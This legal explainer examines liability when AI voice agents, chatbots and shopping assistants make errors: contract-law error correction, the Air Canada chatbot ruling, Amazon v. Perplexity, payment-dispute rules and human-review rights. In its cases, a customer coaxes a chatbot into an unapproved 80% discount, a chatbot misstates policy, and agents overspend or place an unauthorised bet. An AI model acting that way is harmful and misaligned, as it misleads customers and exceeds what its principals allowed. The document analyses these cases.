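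Pressing a button marked "buy" easily meets this test. But the woman who told Rory "I'll pay sixty-five fifty-two on Friday" had no reason to know that her words would set off a charge on Tuesday. She would have had reason to know if Rory had said, "If you say yes, I'll charge your card now."

The Act applies to electronic records, meaning information that can be stored and retrieved. It would not apply to an unrecorded conversation. But a voice agent normally leaves a recording, a transcript or at least an entry in an order system, so the Act probably covers most spoken orders.

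### Undoing a spoken order

In another constructed example, a woman phones a pet shop's voice agent. She wants two bags of dog food at $40 each but, distracted by the dog, asks for ten. The agent says "Thanks, that's on its way" and charges her $400.

Section 10 gives her a way out, because she made a mistake while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, and that agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She has to meet three conditions when she learns of the mistake:

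1. She must promptly tell the shop about it and say that she didn't intend to be bound by the order.
2. She must take reasonable steps to return the goods, or to destroy them if the shop tells her to.
3. She must not have used the goods or had any benefit from them.

The last condition is easy to break by accident. If she opens one of the bags, even one of the two she wanted, the shop can argue that she has benefited from the order. She cannot cancel the purchase of a film she has already watched, because she cannot give back the benefit. But the obligation to act promptly starts only when she learns of the error, which, without a receipt, may be when ten bags arrive at her door.

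The shop cannot remove this right in its terms and conditions. State legislatures have enacted the provision, and the Maine Legislature's *Effect of change or error* follows the model closely.

If the order is read back to her and she says yes, she loses her right under section 10, even if she answered from habit and wasn't listening. The official comment's two examples of an adequate chance to correct an error are a screen that sets out everything the customer entered and a message that she has to accept before the transaction goes through. A spoken question such as "Ten bags for $400, shall I order them?" resembles the second. The question therefore protects the shop too, even when she misses the mistake.

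Implicit confirmation is more doubtful. If the agent says "I'm ordering ten bags now" and places the order without waiting for her to accept, a court would have to decide whether she had a real opportunity to correct the mistake. The shop would probably have trouble arguing that she did.

The right also covers only the customer's own errors. If she said "two" and the software recorded "ten", the shop's system made the mistake, and the Act leaves the dispute to ordinary contract law. She has a good argument under that law, because she never ordered ten bags, but she has to show what she said.

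Another part of section 10 can help if the two sides have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. Suppose the shop promises in its terms to text the customer for approval before any order above $100. If the shop forgets to send the text, and the text would have exposed the error, a customer who followed her side of the procedure can avoid the order.

Under the Act, a company that prevents a customer from storing or printing an electronic record cannot enforce that record against her. This could matter for a payment plan whose terms appear only in a chat that expires, though it is unclear whether a company that only speaks the terms has prevented her from storing or printing them. The Act also treats an acknowledgement as proof that a message arrived, but not that its content arrived intact, so "We've received your order" is poor evidence that she ordered ten bags.

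### When the customer's own assistant makes the mistake

Suppose the woman asks her own shopping assistant for two bags, and it orders ten from the shop. Section 10 doesn't help her, because it covers errors an individual makes while dealing with another person's electronic agent. Here, her software made the error. Even if she had misspoken to the assistant, the section wouldn't apply, because the assistant is her own agent. Under sections 9 and 14, the order is hers.

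This is fair enough between her and the shop, which received an ordinary order for ten bags and had no reason to doubt it. But the company that supplied the assistant was best placed to prevent the mistake, and it is not part of the dispute unless her contract with it, or some other law, makes it so. A payment mandate with a limit of $100 would have protected her better than any of these rules.

| What happened | Does section 10 let her undo the order? | What else she can rely on |
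|---|---|---|
| She misspoke to the shop's agent, which gave her no chance to correct it | Yes, if she meets the conditions | The shop's returns policy |
| She misspoke, then said yes to an accurate readback | No | The law of mistake, if the shop should have noticed |
| The shop's agent misheard her | No, unless an agreed error check applies | She never ordered ten bags |
| Her own assistant ordered the wrong number | No, unless an agreed error check applies | The law of mistake; a claim against the supplier |
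| The television placed the order | It doesn't need to | The order was not her act |

Amazon's Buy for Me, which places orders at other merchants' shops, is harder to classify. To the merchant, it looks like the customer's agent. But in a dispute with Amazon, the customer could argue that she made her mistake while dealing with Amazon's agent. The drafters of 1999 assumed that an electronic agent would belong to one side or the other.

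### The United Nations model law

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that works on trade law, completed its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. The Model Law binds nobody until a country enacts it. In the accompanying guide, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that earlier texts were written on the assumption that each party ran its own system or had somebody run it on its behalf. People now often use systems that they barely control and that third parties operate.

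Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing a system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if she didn't expect the result. To identify that person, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited, what kind of contract it was and how people in the trade usually behave.

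On Rory's line, these factors point to the utility rather than the firm that built the software. With a shopping assistant, they mostly point to the customer, who set it to work and gets the goods. But the supplier controls most of the settings and may earn a commission, which makes the answer less clear. The freedom to agree on a procedure also puts consumers at risk, because a shop's terms could attribute every order from an account to the account holder. Whether the customer could escape such a term would depend on other law, such as rules on unfair terms.

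Article 8, which countries can leave out, softens the rule for unexpected actions. The other party cannot rely on an action if the person behind the system could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. An order for 18,000 bags of dog food to a private house would probably qualify. An order for ten bags would not, and neither would a ticket to the wrong Birmingham, because many people travel there. The article is therefore most useful against absurd errors, which somebody would often have caught anyway, while people remain bound by their assistants' plausible errors.

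Article 8 does not cover slips in speaking or typing, and UNCITRAL refers readers to an older convention that does. The Model Law also does not address any claim that a user may have against the company that supplied her system. But under article 10, a party that breaks a rule cannot escape the consequences just because it used an automated system.

In 2025, the European Law Institute, an independent organisation that proposes legislation, adopted its Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*). These rules cover consumers who have their own assistants, a situation that section 10 leaves out. Like the UN text, they have no legal force unless a legislature adopts them. The companion terms for businesses were still an unapproved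 draft in May 2026.

### Saying yes to an obligation to pay

European Union law already has a stricter rule for the moment of purchase, in article 8 of the Consumer Rights Directive of 2011. It applies to distance contracts that consumers make electronically. Directly before the order, the seller must state the main features, the total price and, where relevant, the duration. The seller must also make sure the consumer explicitly acknowledges an obligation to pay. If she orders by pressing a button, it must carry the words "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. Otherwise the contract does not bind her.

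The European customer can benefit from this even if she made no mistake, by pointing out that the seller never asked her properly. The American customer has to show that she made a mistake and acted promptly.

In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice applied the rule strictly in a case about a hotel booking made by pressing a button marked "complete booking". It held that only the words on the button count, so a seller cannot make up for a vague label with a clear explanation elsewhere on the page.

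The general requirement of an explicit acknowledgement doesn't depend on a button, so it applies to spoken orders too. A voice agent could say: "This plan costs €40 a month for twelve months, €480 in all. If you say 'order', you will have to pay that. Do you want to order?" A customer who then says "order" has acknowledged the obligation about as clearly as speech allows. Answering "Yes, lovely" to "Shall I set that up for you?" is a much weaker acknowledgement. By analogy with the hotel case, a court might consider only that last question and ignore a price the agent mentioned three minutes earlier.

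It is less certain that this rule covers a phone call answered by software. The Directive treats telephone sales separately and lets member states require written consent before the consumer is bound. A seller that sends the price by text message and waits for a reply would have better evidence under either approach.

When a consumer's own assistant presses the button, the consumer has not personally acknowledged anything. Treating the press as hers could bind her to a price she never saw. But if it never counted as hers, she could send an assistant shopping and then refuse to pay for any purchase she regretted. One solution would be for her to acknowledge the obligation when she instructs the assistant, with a maximum price in front of her. The Directive does not cover this, so a court or a new law will have to settle it.

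### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known decision applying such principles to a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal issued in 2024. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket first and claim the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the airline's website said that he couldn't, and Air Canada refused his claim.

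Barry Sookman, who has written a textbook on internet law, sets out the tribunal's reasoning. Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, so he had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly gave him false information, and that he suffered a loss by reasonably relying on it. The airline replied that it wasn't responsible for what its agents or representatives said, including chatbots. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the claim "a remarkable submission". In its view, the chatbot was part of the website, and the airline was responsible for all of it.

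Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the other page. The tribunal asked why he should have trusted that page more than the chatbot, or checked one part of the site against another. He would not have bought the last-minute ticket at full price if he had known the correct rule. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages.

People often cite the case for more than it decided. It binds no other court, and it concerned a false statement by a chatbot that changed nothing in Moffatt's booking. Where the agent's false assurance came after the cancellation, as with the cancelled Delta flight, the passenger could not easily claim that she lost her seat by relying on it. She would do better to argue that the cancellation was the airline's act and that she hadn't asked for it.

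The tribunal's finding also rested on negligence, and Air Canada offered no information about how its chatbot worked. Sookman suggests that a company might rely on a disclaimer in its terms or defend itself by showing how it had trained and tested its system. Such evidence could help against a claim of negligence, but it would help much less if the question were whether the company had made a contract, because a contract can bind a company that took every care. Sookman later added a report that the chatbot was not built with AI, in which case the tribunal in *Moffatt* applied an old principle to old technology.

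### Computers that contract and trade by mistake

The principle is at least fifty years old. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), an American federal appeals court held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had made and the company did not want to honour. "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," the court wrote, attributing the result to the people who had supplied the computer's information and instructions.

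That reasoning fits a program that follows fixed rules, but it is a little strained for a language model, whose developers cannot trace every answer to an instruction. The conclusion holds either way, because the insurer chose to let a computer renew policies and the customer had no way to check the computer's work. Both would still be true if the insurer used a language model today.

In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal decided *Quoine v. B2C2*, a dispute over trades in which computer programs acted for both sides. A fault at Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange cut its software off from outside market prices. B2C2, a trading firm, had given its program an emergency price for when it lacked market data. The programs then made a series of trades at about 250 times the going rate, earning B2C2 a large profit. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

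Quoine argued that the traders on the losing side had dealt by mistake. Under the law the court applied, a mistake would release them only if B2C2 had known of it, and nobody at B2C2 had been watching the trades. The majority therefore considered what B2C2's programmer had known and intended from when he wrote the software up to the time of the trades. He had set the emergency price as a precaution and had not planned to exploit anyone's error, so the contracts stood and Quoine was liable for reversing them. One judge disagreed because he thought any reasonable trader who saw those prices would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

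The majority's test works when a program does exactly what its author wrote. With a language model, perhaps nobody considered the situation in advance, so asking what the programmer knew may produce no answer. The dissenting judge's question is easier to apply, and UNCITRAL's article 8 is closer to it, since it is enough that the other side should have known. This test would often help a customer whose assistant makes a wild error, but it would hurt her when a company's agent offers her something at an absurdly low price.

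### A bargain that is too good

Suppose a chatbot offers a discount that the company never approved. Lawyers distinguish an agent's actual authority, which is what the company allows it to do, from its apparent authority, which is what the company's own conduct leads a reasonable customer to believe it allows. A shop assistant behind the till may have orders to refer every discount to a manager, but a customer who is given 10% off has no way of knowing that and can normally keep the discount.

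In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa argues that courts should apply the same doctrine to chatbots. The company chooses the software, sets its limits and puts it on an official page under its own brand, and the customer cannot see those limits. In her view, a standard disclaimer should not change this. She answers the objection that such liability would discourage new services by arguing that companies should bear the foreseeable risks of tools they choose to use. She is right about the incentive, because a company that can disown its chatbot's promises has little reason to check them.

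This argument is in some tension with the rulings that call software a tool, because apparent authority developed for agents who are people. If a chatbot is part of the company's website, as the tribunal held in *Moffatt*, then its offer is the company's own, and there is no need to ask what authority it had. For an ordinary discount, both approaches give the same result.

A customer who knows that an offer is a mistake generally cannot hold the seller to it. In many places, the same is true if the mistake was obvious, even if she did not notice it. Apparent authority has a similar limit, since it protects only reasonable beliefs.

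Hinojosa describes a British dispute that tests this limit. Her only source is an anonymous Reddit post from February 2026, so the dispute may not have happened as described, or at all. According to the post, a customer spent an hour persuading a small firm's chatbot to create a discount and then raise it to 80%. The ordering system rejected the code the chatbot produced, but the customer paid a deposit on an order of more than £8,000 and typed the code into the comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit.

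On those facts the owner should win. A customer who has had to push for an hour has good reason to suspect that the seller never meant to agree, and the rejected code was a second warning. The size of the discount doesn't settle it alone, because shops do sometimes sell stock at 80% off. If the chatbot had volunteered 20% in its first reply and the system had accepted the code, the customer's case would be strong. In cases between these two, much depends on whether the customer had reason to think that a person or a proper pricing system had approved the offer.

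### Amazon's refusal and the customer's permission

A customer can authorise her assistant to spend her money, but it is less clear whether she can authorise it to enter a shop whose owner doesn't want it there. That question is the background to *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the most important ruling so far on outside shopping agents.

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for the user. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that the browser runs on the user's own computer. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that it did not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. Comet still did not send an identifier that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

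In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the court decides the case. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that she found strong evidence that Comet had entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's authorisation. She considered it a close question, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The order never took effect because the courts suspended it during the appeal, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026).

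On 4 August the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, set the injunction aside. It reasoned that the hacking law applies to a person who accesses a computer, and that the assistant is a tool. The user's browser communicated directly with Amazon's servers, but Perplexity's servers did not. On the evidence before it, the court therefore concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, with some help from Perplexity. It did not decide whether a user's permission outweighs a platform's refusal.

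The outcome depends on where the browser runs, which a customer never sees. If Perplexity ran it on its own servers, she could make the same request and receive the same parcel, but Perplexity might be the one accessing Amazon. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (Kieran McCarthy, 2026; not the Delta passenger) approves of the decision but stresses how narrow it is. The judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds.

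They were also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. Yet the ruling treats the user as the person who gained access, which also carries some risk for her. A footnote adds that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and comments on the case alongside McCarthy, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. Amazon seems unlikely to sue its own customers over a browser. Closing their accounts would be cheaper, and would still harm customers who have years of purchases on them.

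On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court refused on 10 September, MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon then filed an amended complaint, alleging that Perplexity told the appeals court something its own servers contradict. If that statement concerned who connects to Amazon, and Amazon can prove it was false, the factual basis of the August ruling would be in doubt.

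At a hearing on 20 November, the judge suggested that a claim about the actions of Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, she had narrowed the amended suit but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Amazon still has to prove those claims. Perplexity could be found to have broken the hacking law on one device but not on another.

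For now, the ruling offers some reassurance to a shopper in the western United States whose agent runs in a browser on her own computer. But Amazon can still block the agent by technical means, and its terms may still forbid her to use it.

### Responsible like an employer

The position of a company that deploys an agent is simpler, at least in Britain. The Competition and Markets Authority's guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026), tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another firm designed or supplied it. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate the people affected.

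The guidance also says that a responsible business should test an agent before using it, have people check its decisions regularly, and correct problems quickly, especially if the agent deals with many customers. For refunds, somebody with suitable experience should check that the agent follows both the law and the company's returns policy. A utility that bought Rory from a supplier would still be responsible for a wrong charge, though it might recover its losses from the supplier under their contract.

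This is a regulator's account of the law, and no court has to follow it. It is also about how businesses treat consumers, so it doesn't cover when an agent's mistake creates a binding contract. But the comparison with an employee is useful, because a shop that charges a customer twice can't keep the extra money on the grounds that the cashier was new.

Customers who use their own agents are in a similar legal position but have far fewer resources. Grok Bot telephones businesses for paying subscribers, waits on hold, negotiates bills and books appointments. Under its terms, the subscriber remains legally responsible for the calls, including for complying with laws on call recording and automated calling, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026).

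The term is consistent with the principle that the user of a tool is responsible for what it does. But a subscriber who wants $10 off her broadband bill can't test the agent on a thousand practice calls, negotiate with the supplier or employ someone to review the results, as a utility can. She may not know that some American states require everyone on a call to agree before anybody records it, and she has little say in how the service makes its calls. The term also settles matters only between her and the provider, so it doesn't determine whether a regulator or a court will hold the provider to duties of its own.

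Suppose Grok Bot rings Rory's line to negotiate a payment plan and accepts twelve instalments when the subscriber wanted six. Under section 14, the two programs can make a binding agreement that no person has read. Section 10 doesn't let her undo it, because the mistake was her own agent's and twelve instalments would not seem odd to the utility. She could follow the call on Grok Bot's live transcript and perhaps step in before the agent accepts, but she pays for the service to avoid spending her evening on such calls.

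## Complaints, refunds and human review

A customer can be legally entitled to a correction and still not get one, because she has to notice the error, reach somebody who can change the record and persuade that person with evidence. Complaint data give some idea of where people get stuck, but not of how often automated agents fail.

### What people complain about

In June 2026 the Better Business Bureau (BBB), a North American network that collects complaints about businesses, published a study of AI in customer service. KRCU's *Consumer Handbook* gives the BBB's yearly counts of complaints and reviews that mention AI or automation.

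| Year | Complaints | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 22,351 | 3,840 |
| 2024 | 25,372 | 6,061 |
| 2025 | 33,809 | 6,631 |

The Better Business Bureau (BBB) says that complaints rose by 51% in two years, and that more than 90% of nearly 20,000 customer reviews that mentioned AI services were negative. Brown (2026) reports in *90% of BBB customer reviews that mention AI services express negative experience* that many customers felt ignored when they couldn't reach a human.

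The yearly figures add up to 81,532 complaints and 16,532 reviews, but the BBB's headline totals are nearly 100,000 and nearly 20,000. If complaints and reviews continued at their 2025 pace, roughly the first half of 2026 would account for both differences, which is consistent with a study published in June.

These counts don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many automated conversations took place. Suppose companies handled 100 million such conversations in 2023 and 200 million in 2025. Complaints would then have fallen from 224 to 169 per million, even though their number rose by half. A complaint that mentions automation may also be mainly about a late parcel, with only a brief criticism of the phone menu. The counts also miss errors that customers never notice.

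The 90% figure has a similar problem, because people who are content with a chatbot seldom write to the BBB about it. The BBB counted what people had chosen to send in, although Quad Cities Regional Business Journal's *BBB survey finds consumers have negative sentiment for AI* (2026) calls the study a survey.

Surveys of broader groups find less anger. *AI in Financial Services 2025 Report* (2026), by the independent consumer organisation Consumer Reports, found that chatbots were the most common form of AI Americans had encountered in financial services. More people felt negative than positive about the chatbots, whereas 70% of those who had encountered AI in a fraud alert felt positive. Small (2026) reports a finding by Qualtrics, which sells customer-experience software, that nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit from it. That was four times the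 rate for AI in general, but about four in five still saw some benefit. According to Qualtrics' *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks*, the data came from more than 20,000 consumers in 14 countries.

Deployers also have trouble with AI agents, if a survey commissioned by Sinch is right. ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service* reports that 74% of more than 2,500 industry leaders had shut down or rolled back an AI agent. Sinch sells communications infrastructure, and its product chief used the results to argue that such infrastructure should provide more of the safety systems. Only about two-thirds of respondents had agents running, so some of the withdrawn agents may have been pilots. The most useful finding for complaints is that 16% of respondents gave a lack of auditability as the leading reason for a withdrawal, because a company that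 cannot reconstruct what its agent did cannot settle a customer's complaint about it.

### Audits of tax agencies

Auditors can put the same question to a service many times and check the answers, which complaint data don't allow. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), tested the IRS chatbot for people who owe tax this way. TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) reports that auditors typed in 53 keywords, and the chatbot failed to recognise 44 of them or gave an insufficient response. For some keywords, it displayed programming code. The chatbot did better when auditors used its menus, with faults in 29 of 206 paths.

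This chatbot uses preprogrammed answers and no generative AI, so the results are weak evidence about newer systems. The IRS's failure to check its own service is more worrying. After a session, the chatbot asks whether the information was helpful and thanks the taxpayer for feedback that will "help improve our service". IRS officials told the auditors that they neither collect nor review the answers. MeriTalk reports that 80% of taxpayers in IRS surveys found the agency's chatbots unhelpful, so the IRS must have collected some feedback, perhaps about its other chatbots.

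The audit covered only typed chat, so TIGTA did not test the IRS voice bot. Since June 2022, that bot has let callers who pass an identity check set up instalment agreements and make payments. It is the closest official counterpart to Rory, the utility's billing agent.

Taxpayers also can't learn much about the bots from the IRS's usual measure of telephone service. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) says that the agency reported a "level of service" of 60% on its main lines in fiscal year 2025, although only 26% of callers spoke to an employee. The measure left out about 27 million calls that went to voice bots and 11 million in which the caller hung up before joining a queue. Some of the people who reached a bot presumably got what they wanted, but the measure doesn't separate them from those who gave up. The IRS says it replaced the measure in January 2026,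 according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *MSP #3*.

Human agents set a lower standard than one might expect. TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026) assessed certain IRS telephone lines and found that the caller did not receive good service in 52 of 200 recorded calls (26%), according to the Journal of Accountancy. TIGTA estimates that this happened to about a million taxpayers in three months.

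In Canada, auditors placed 167 calls to the tax agency's contact centres in 2025. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* reports that agents accurately answered only 17% of general questions about individual tax, compared with 54% on business tax and 56% on benefits. The agency's chatbot, Charlie, answered two of the auditors' six questions correctly, while other public AI tools answered five. The headline of Unpublished's *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (2025) calls Charlie "wrong most of the time".

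Morrison (2025) reports the auditors' finding that a taxpayer was more likely to get an accurate answer from Charlie than from an agent. That holds for the questions on individual tax, but agents did better on the other two subjects. Six questions are also far too few to measure accuracy, because two correct answers out of six are compatible with a true accuracy of about 4% to 78%. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025) describes a later plan to let a generative chatbot draw on more than 18,000 web pages instead of 6,000. More pages should let it answer more questions, though not necessarily more accurately.

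The same audit, the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency’s contact centres* (2025), also found that agents were much more accurate on questions about a caller's own account, which is more encouraging for a customer who wants an error corrected. However, callers who chose to speak to an agent first had to wait 31 minutes on average.

### Sent $400 instead of $40

In a hypothetical case, a woman tells an assistant to send $40 to a neighbour who bought her a concert ticket, and it sends $400 from her bank account. The simplest remedy is for the neighbour to return the extra $360, as the law generally requires of someone who receives money by mistake. But he might have spent it and stopped answering his phone.

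In the United States, Regulation E governs most electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, but not from business accounts (Experian, *What Is Regulation E and How Can It Help You?*). In *What Is Regulation E and How Does It Impact Your Bank Account?*, Bessette and Clarke summarise it as protection against unauthorised or incorrect transfers if the customer tells her bank promptly. Whether it helps here depends on how the regulation defines "unauthorised" and "incorrect", and on who ran the assistant.

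A transfer is unauthorised if somebody other than the customer starts it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. But if she has given another person her card, code or other means of access, that person's transfers are not unauthorised, even when they go beyond what she allowed. This exception ends once she tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers.

The regulation's list of errors is wider. It includes unauthorised transfers, bookkeeping mistakes by the bank, transfers missing from a statement and incorrect transfers, though the regulation does not define "incorrect".

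If the bank's own assistant misrecognised "forty" as "four hundred", the woman has a strong claim, because she told the bank to send $40 and it sent $400, which is an incorrect transfer in the ordinary sense. Her claim is much weaker if she said yes to the prompt "Send $400?" without listening, because the bank then carried out the instruction she confirmed.

She is in a worse position if she used an outside assistant that uses her login. The law may treat the software as her tool, in which case she started the transfer herself, or treat the supplier as another person to whom she gave access. Neither reading makes the transfer unauthorised. She can still call it incorrect, but the bank will say that it made no mistake, because it received an order for $400 and sent $400.

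Backbase's *AI in banking* makes the same point with the example of a man who gives a friend his card to buy a sandwich and finds that the friend has bought a Tesla. Backbase sells software to banks, but its reading fits the exception. The exception is narrower than the example may suggest. A customer who gives an assistant access is still protected against a thief who steals the login and against the bank's own errors. If she allowed the assistant to send no more than $100 at a time and the bank agreed to enforce that limit, she may also be able to argue that the bank made an incorrect transfer by letting a $400 payment through, because she never gave the assistant the means to send that much. No rule written with such limits in mind settles the question.

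### Deadlines, and software that handles the dispute

The woman has to report the error within 60 days after the bank sends the first statement that shows it. If the assistant makes the transfer on 1 March and the bank sends the statement on 31 March, she has until 30 May. She can phone, but the bank may ask her to confirm the report in writing within ten business days.

The bank then has ten business days to investigate. It can take up to 45 days if it first credits her account with the disputed $360, and up to 90 days for certain transactions, including debit card purchases in shops and transfers abroad. Once it finds an error, it has one business day to correct it. If it finds none, it must explain why in writing and, if she asks, give her copies of the documents it relied on.

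These duties come from a statute and its implementing regulation, so they still apply while the agency that enforces them, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, works at reduced capacity. Seiright, a company that installs AI agents to handle such disputes, makes this point to its client banks and credit unions. Their customers may therefore report one AI agent's error to another, which might file "your assistant sent too much" as a general enquiry with no deadline. Customers should use the words "error" and "incorrect transfer" and ask for a reference number.

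### Credit cards, and the British and European rules

Credit cards come under a different American rule, Regulation Z. Suppose the woman asks for a $40 T-shirt and the assistant uses her card to buy $400 worth of concert merchandise. The card company can make her pay if the assistant had actual, implied or apparent authority, and *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, says this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. The paper adds that a cardholder can dispute a charge for goods that she did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed, so the woman could refuse the parcel and dispute the charge. In practice, the shop rather than the bank would bear the loss, even though the shop had correctly filled the order it received.

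Someone who transfers money to a neighbour has no parcel to refuse. For small purchases from shops a user doesn't know, giving an assistant a credit card is therefore safer than giving it access to a bank account.

In Britain and the European Union, a bank normally has to refund a payment by the end of the next business day if the payer didn't consent to it in the way she and the bank had agreed. The bank has to prove that she authorised the payment, and a record that somebody used her login isn't always enough. Banks also often have to ask her to approve an electronic payment through a check tied to its exact amount and recipient. If the assistant tries to send £400, her phone should show £400 before she approves the payment with her thumbprint.

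This protects customers much better than arguing about a refund afterwards, but banks can exempt some payments, such as small ones and those to people on the customer's trusted list. A woman who approves a £400 payment from habit has consented to it in the agreed form and would find it hard to get the money back from her bank. If she gave her password to an assistant that no financial regulator supervises, the bank may also argue that she was grossly negligent, which could leave her with the whole loss.

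| Rules | Customer's deadline | Bank's deadline | Main difficulty in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation E (US bank transfers and debit cards) | 60 days after the bank sends the statement | 10 business days, or usually 45 days with a provisional credit | She gave the assistant access |
| Regulation Z (US credit cards) | 60 days after the first statement, in writing | Two billing cycles, and no more than 90 days | The assistant may have had apparent authority |
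| UK and EU payment rules | Without undue delay, and within 13 months | End of the next business day, if the payment was unauthorised | She may have approved the larger amount |

American Banker quotes a warning about "people losing all of their funds and not knowing how to get the relief". Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, describes a case in which a woman asks her agent to change $10,000 into Canadian dollars and the agent loses the money on an unauthorised bet. He writes that at present nobody has to pay her back. That is too broad, because a bank that ran the agent itself would have duties to its customer, but it is close to the truth for an unintentional error by an outside assistant.

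Better records alone do not fill this gap. Google's payment protocol uses signed mandates that can show exactly how an agent spent the money, but Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, objects that this does not help when the agent buys something the user did not approve. The evidence may still be worth having, since a mandate for $40 next to a payment of $400 would show that the agent overspent. But someone must be obliged to act on it. In an illustrative case in *Agentic AI and consumers*, the CMA suggests that a personal finance agent should come with clear liability if it acts outside the customer's instructions. This is a suggestion about good practice, which British customers cannot sue to enforce.

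### Which decisions a person must review

If the bank's software rejects the woman's claim for the missing money, she may be able to insist, in Europe, that a person review the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on the person concerned. An automated refusal of a loan clearly qualifies, but adding the wrong film to her shopping cart does not.

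The original transfer fits badly, because the assistant was carrying out an instruction rather than judging her. The rejected refund fits better, since it determines whether she gets money she may be legally entitled to. Whether a payment plan fits depends largely on her circumstances, because three instalments instead of six may inconvenience one household and lead to disconnection for another.

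To fall outside the rule, a company needs an employee who considers each case and can change the result. Having someone press "approve" after every automated decision is not enough. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice also held that a credit score can itself be the decision if the lender that receives it relies heavily on it. Otherwise both companies could avoid the rule, the scoring company by saying that it had made no decision and the lender by saying that its staff had made it.

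Where Article 22 applies, a company may decide by software alone only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law allows it, or she has given explicit consent. If the company relies on a contract or consent, she must at least be able to give her point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

Britain replaced this article through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. They allow companies to make most significant decisions automatically without fitting one of the three exceptions, but keep tighter limits for sensitive information such as health data. Human involvement now counts only if it is "meaningful". A company that makes a significant decision automatically must tell the customer about it and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

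The British version makes it easier for a utility to let software decide on payment plans. For a customer who has already received a bad decision, the two sets of safeguards are much alike. Neither guarantees her a refund or any other outcome she wants, and neither sets a review deadline that would help her if the electricity company plans to cut her off within days.

### Reaching a human

A customer is more likely to ask for a person, or for written proof, if she knows that she is talking to a machine. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required suppliers to design AI systems that talk to people so that those people are told they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. American rules vary by state. In Utah, a business must disclose that it is using generative AI if a customer clearly asks. California bans using undisclosed bots to try to mislead people in order to sell them something,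 but that law applies to websites and apps, so it does little for someone on the telephone.

Telling a customer that she is talking to an automated assistant doesn't help her if the next menu leads back to the same assistant. BBB customers complained that they couldn't reach a person.

Spain has gone further than most countries. Its customer-service law of December 2025 applies to large companies and to suppliers of basic services such as water, energy and telecoms. These companies may not offer automated service alone, and must provide a person to any customer who asks for one. On average, they must answer 95% of calls within three minutes. The law came into force at the end of 2025 but gave companies twelve months to adapt, so it is too early to know how well these duties work.

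EU-wide rights to deal with a human are narrower. Under rules that apply from June 2026, a consumer buying a financial service at a distance can ask for a person if the seller uses a chatbot or similar tool, before signing and, in justified cases, afterwards. Online platforms must also give users a way to contact them that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. Britain and the United States have no general right of this kind.

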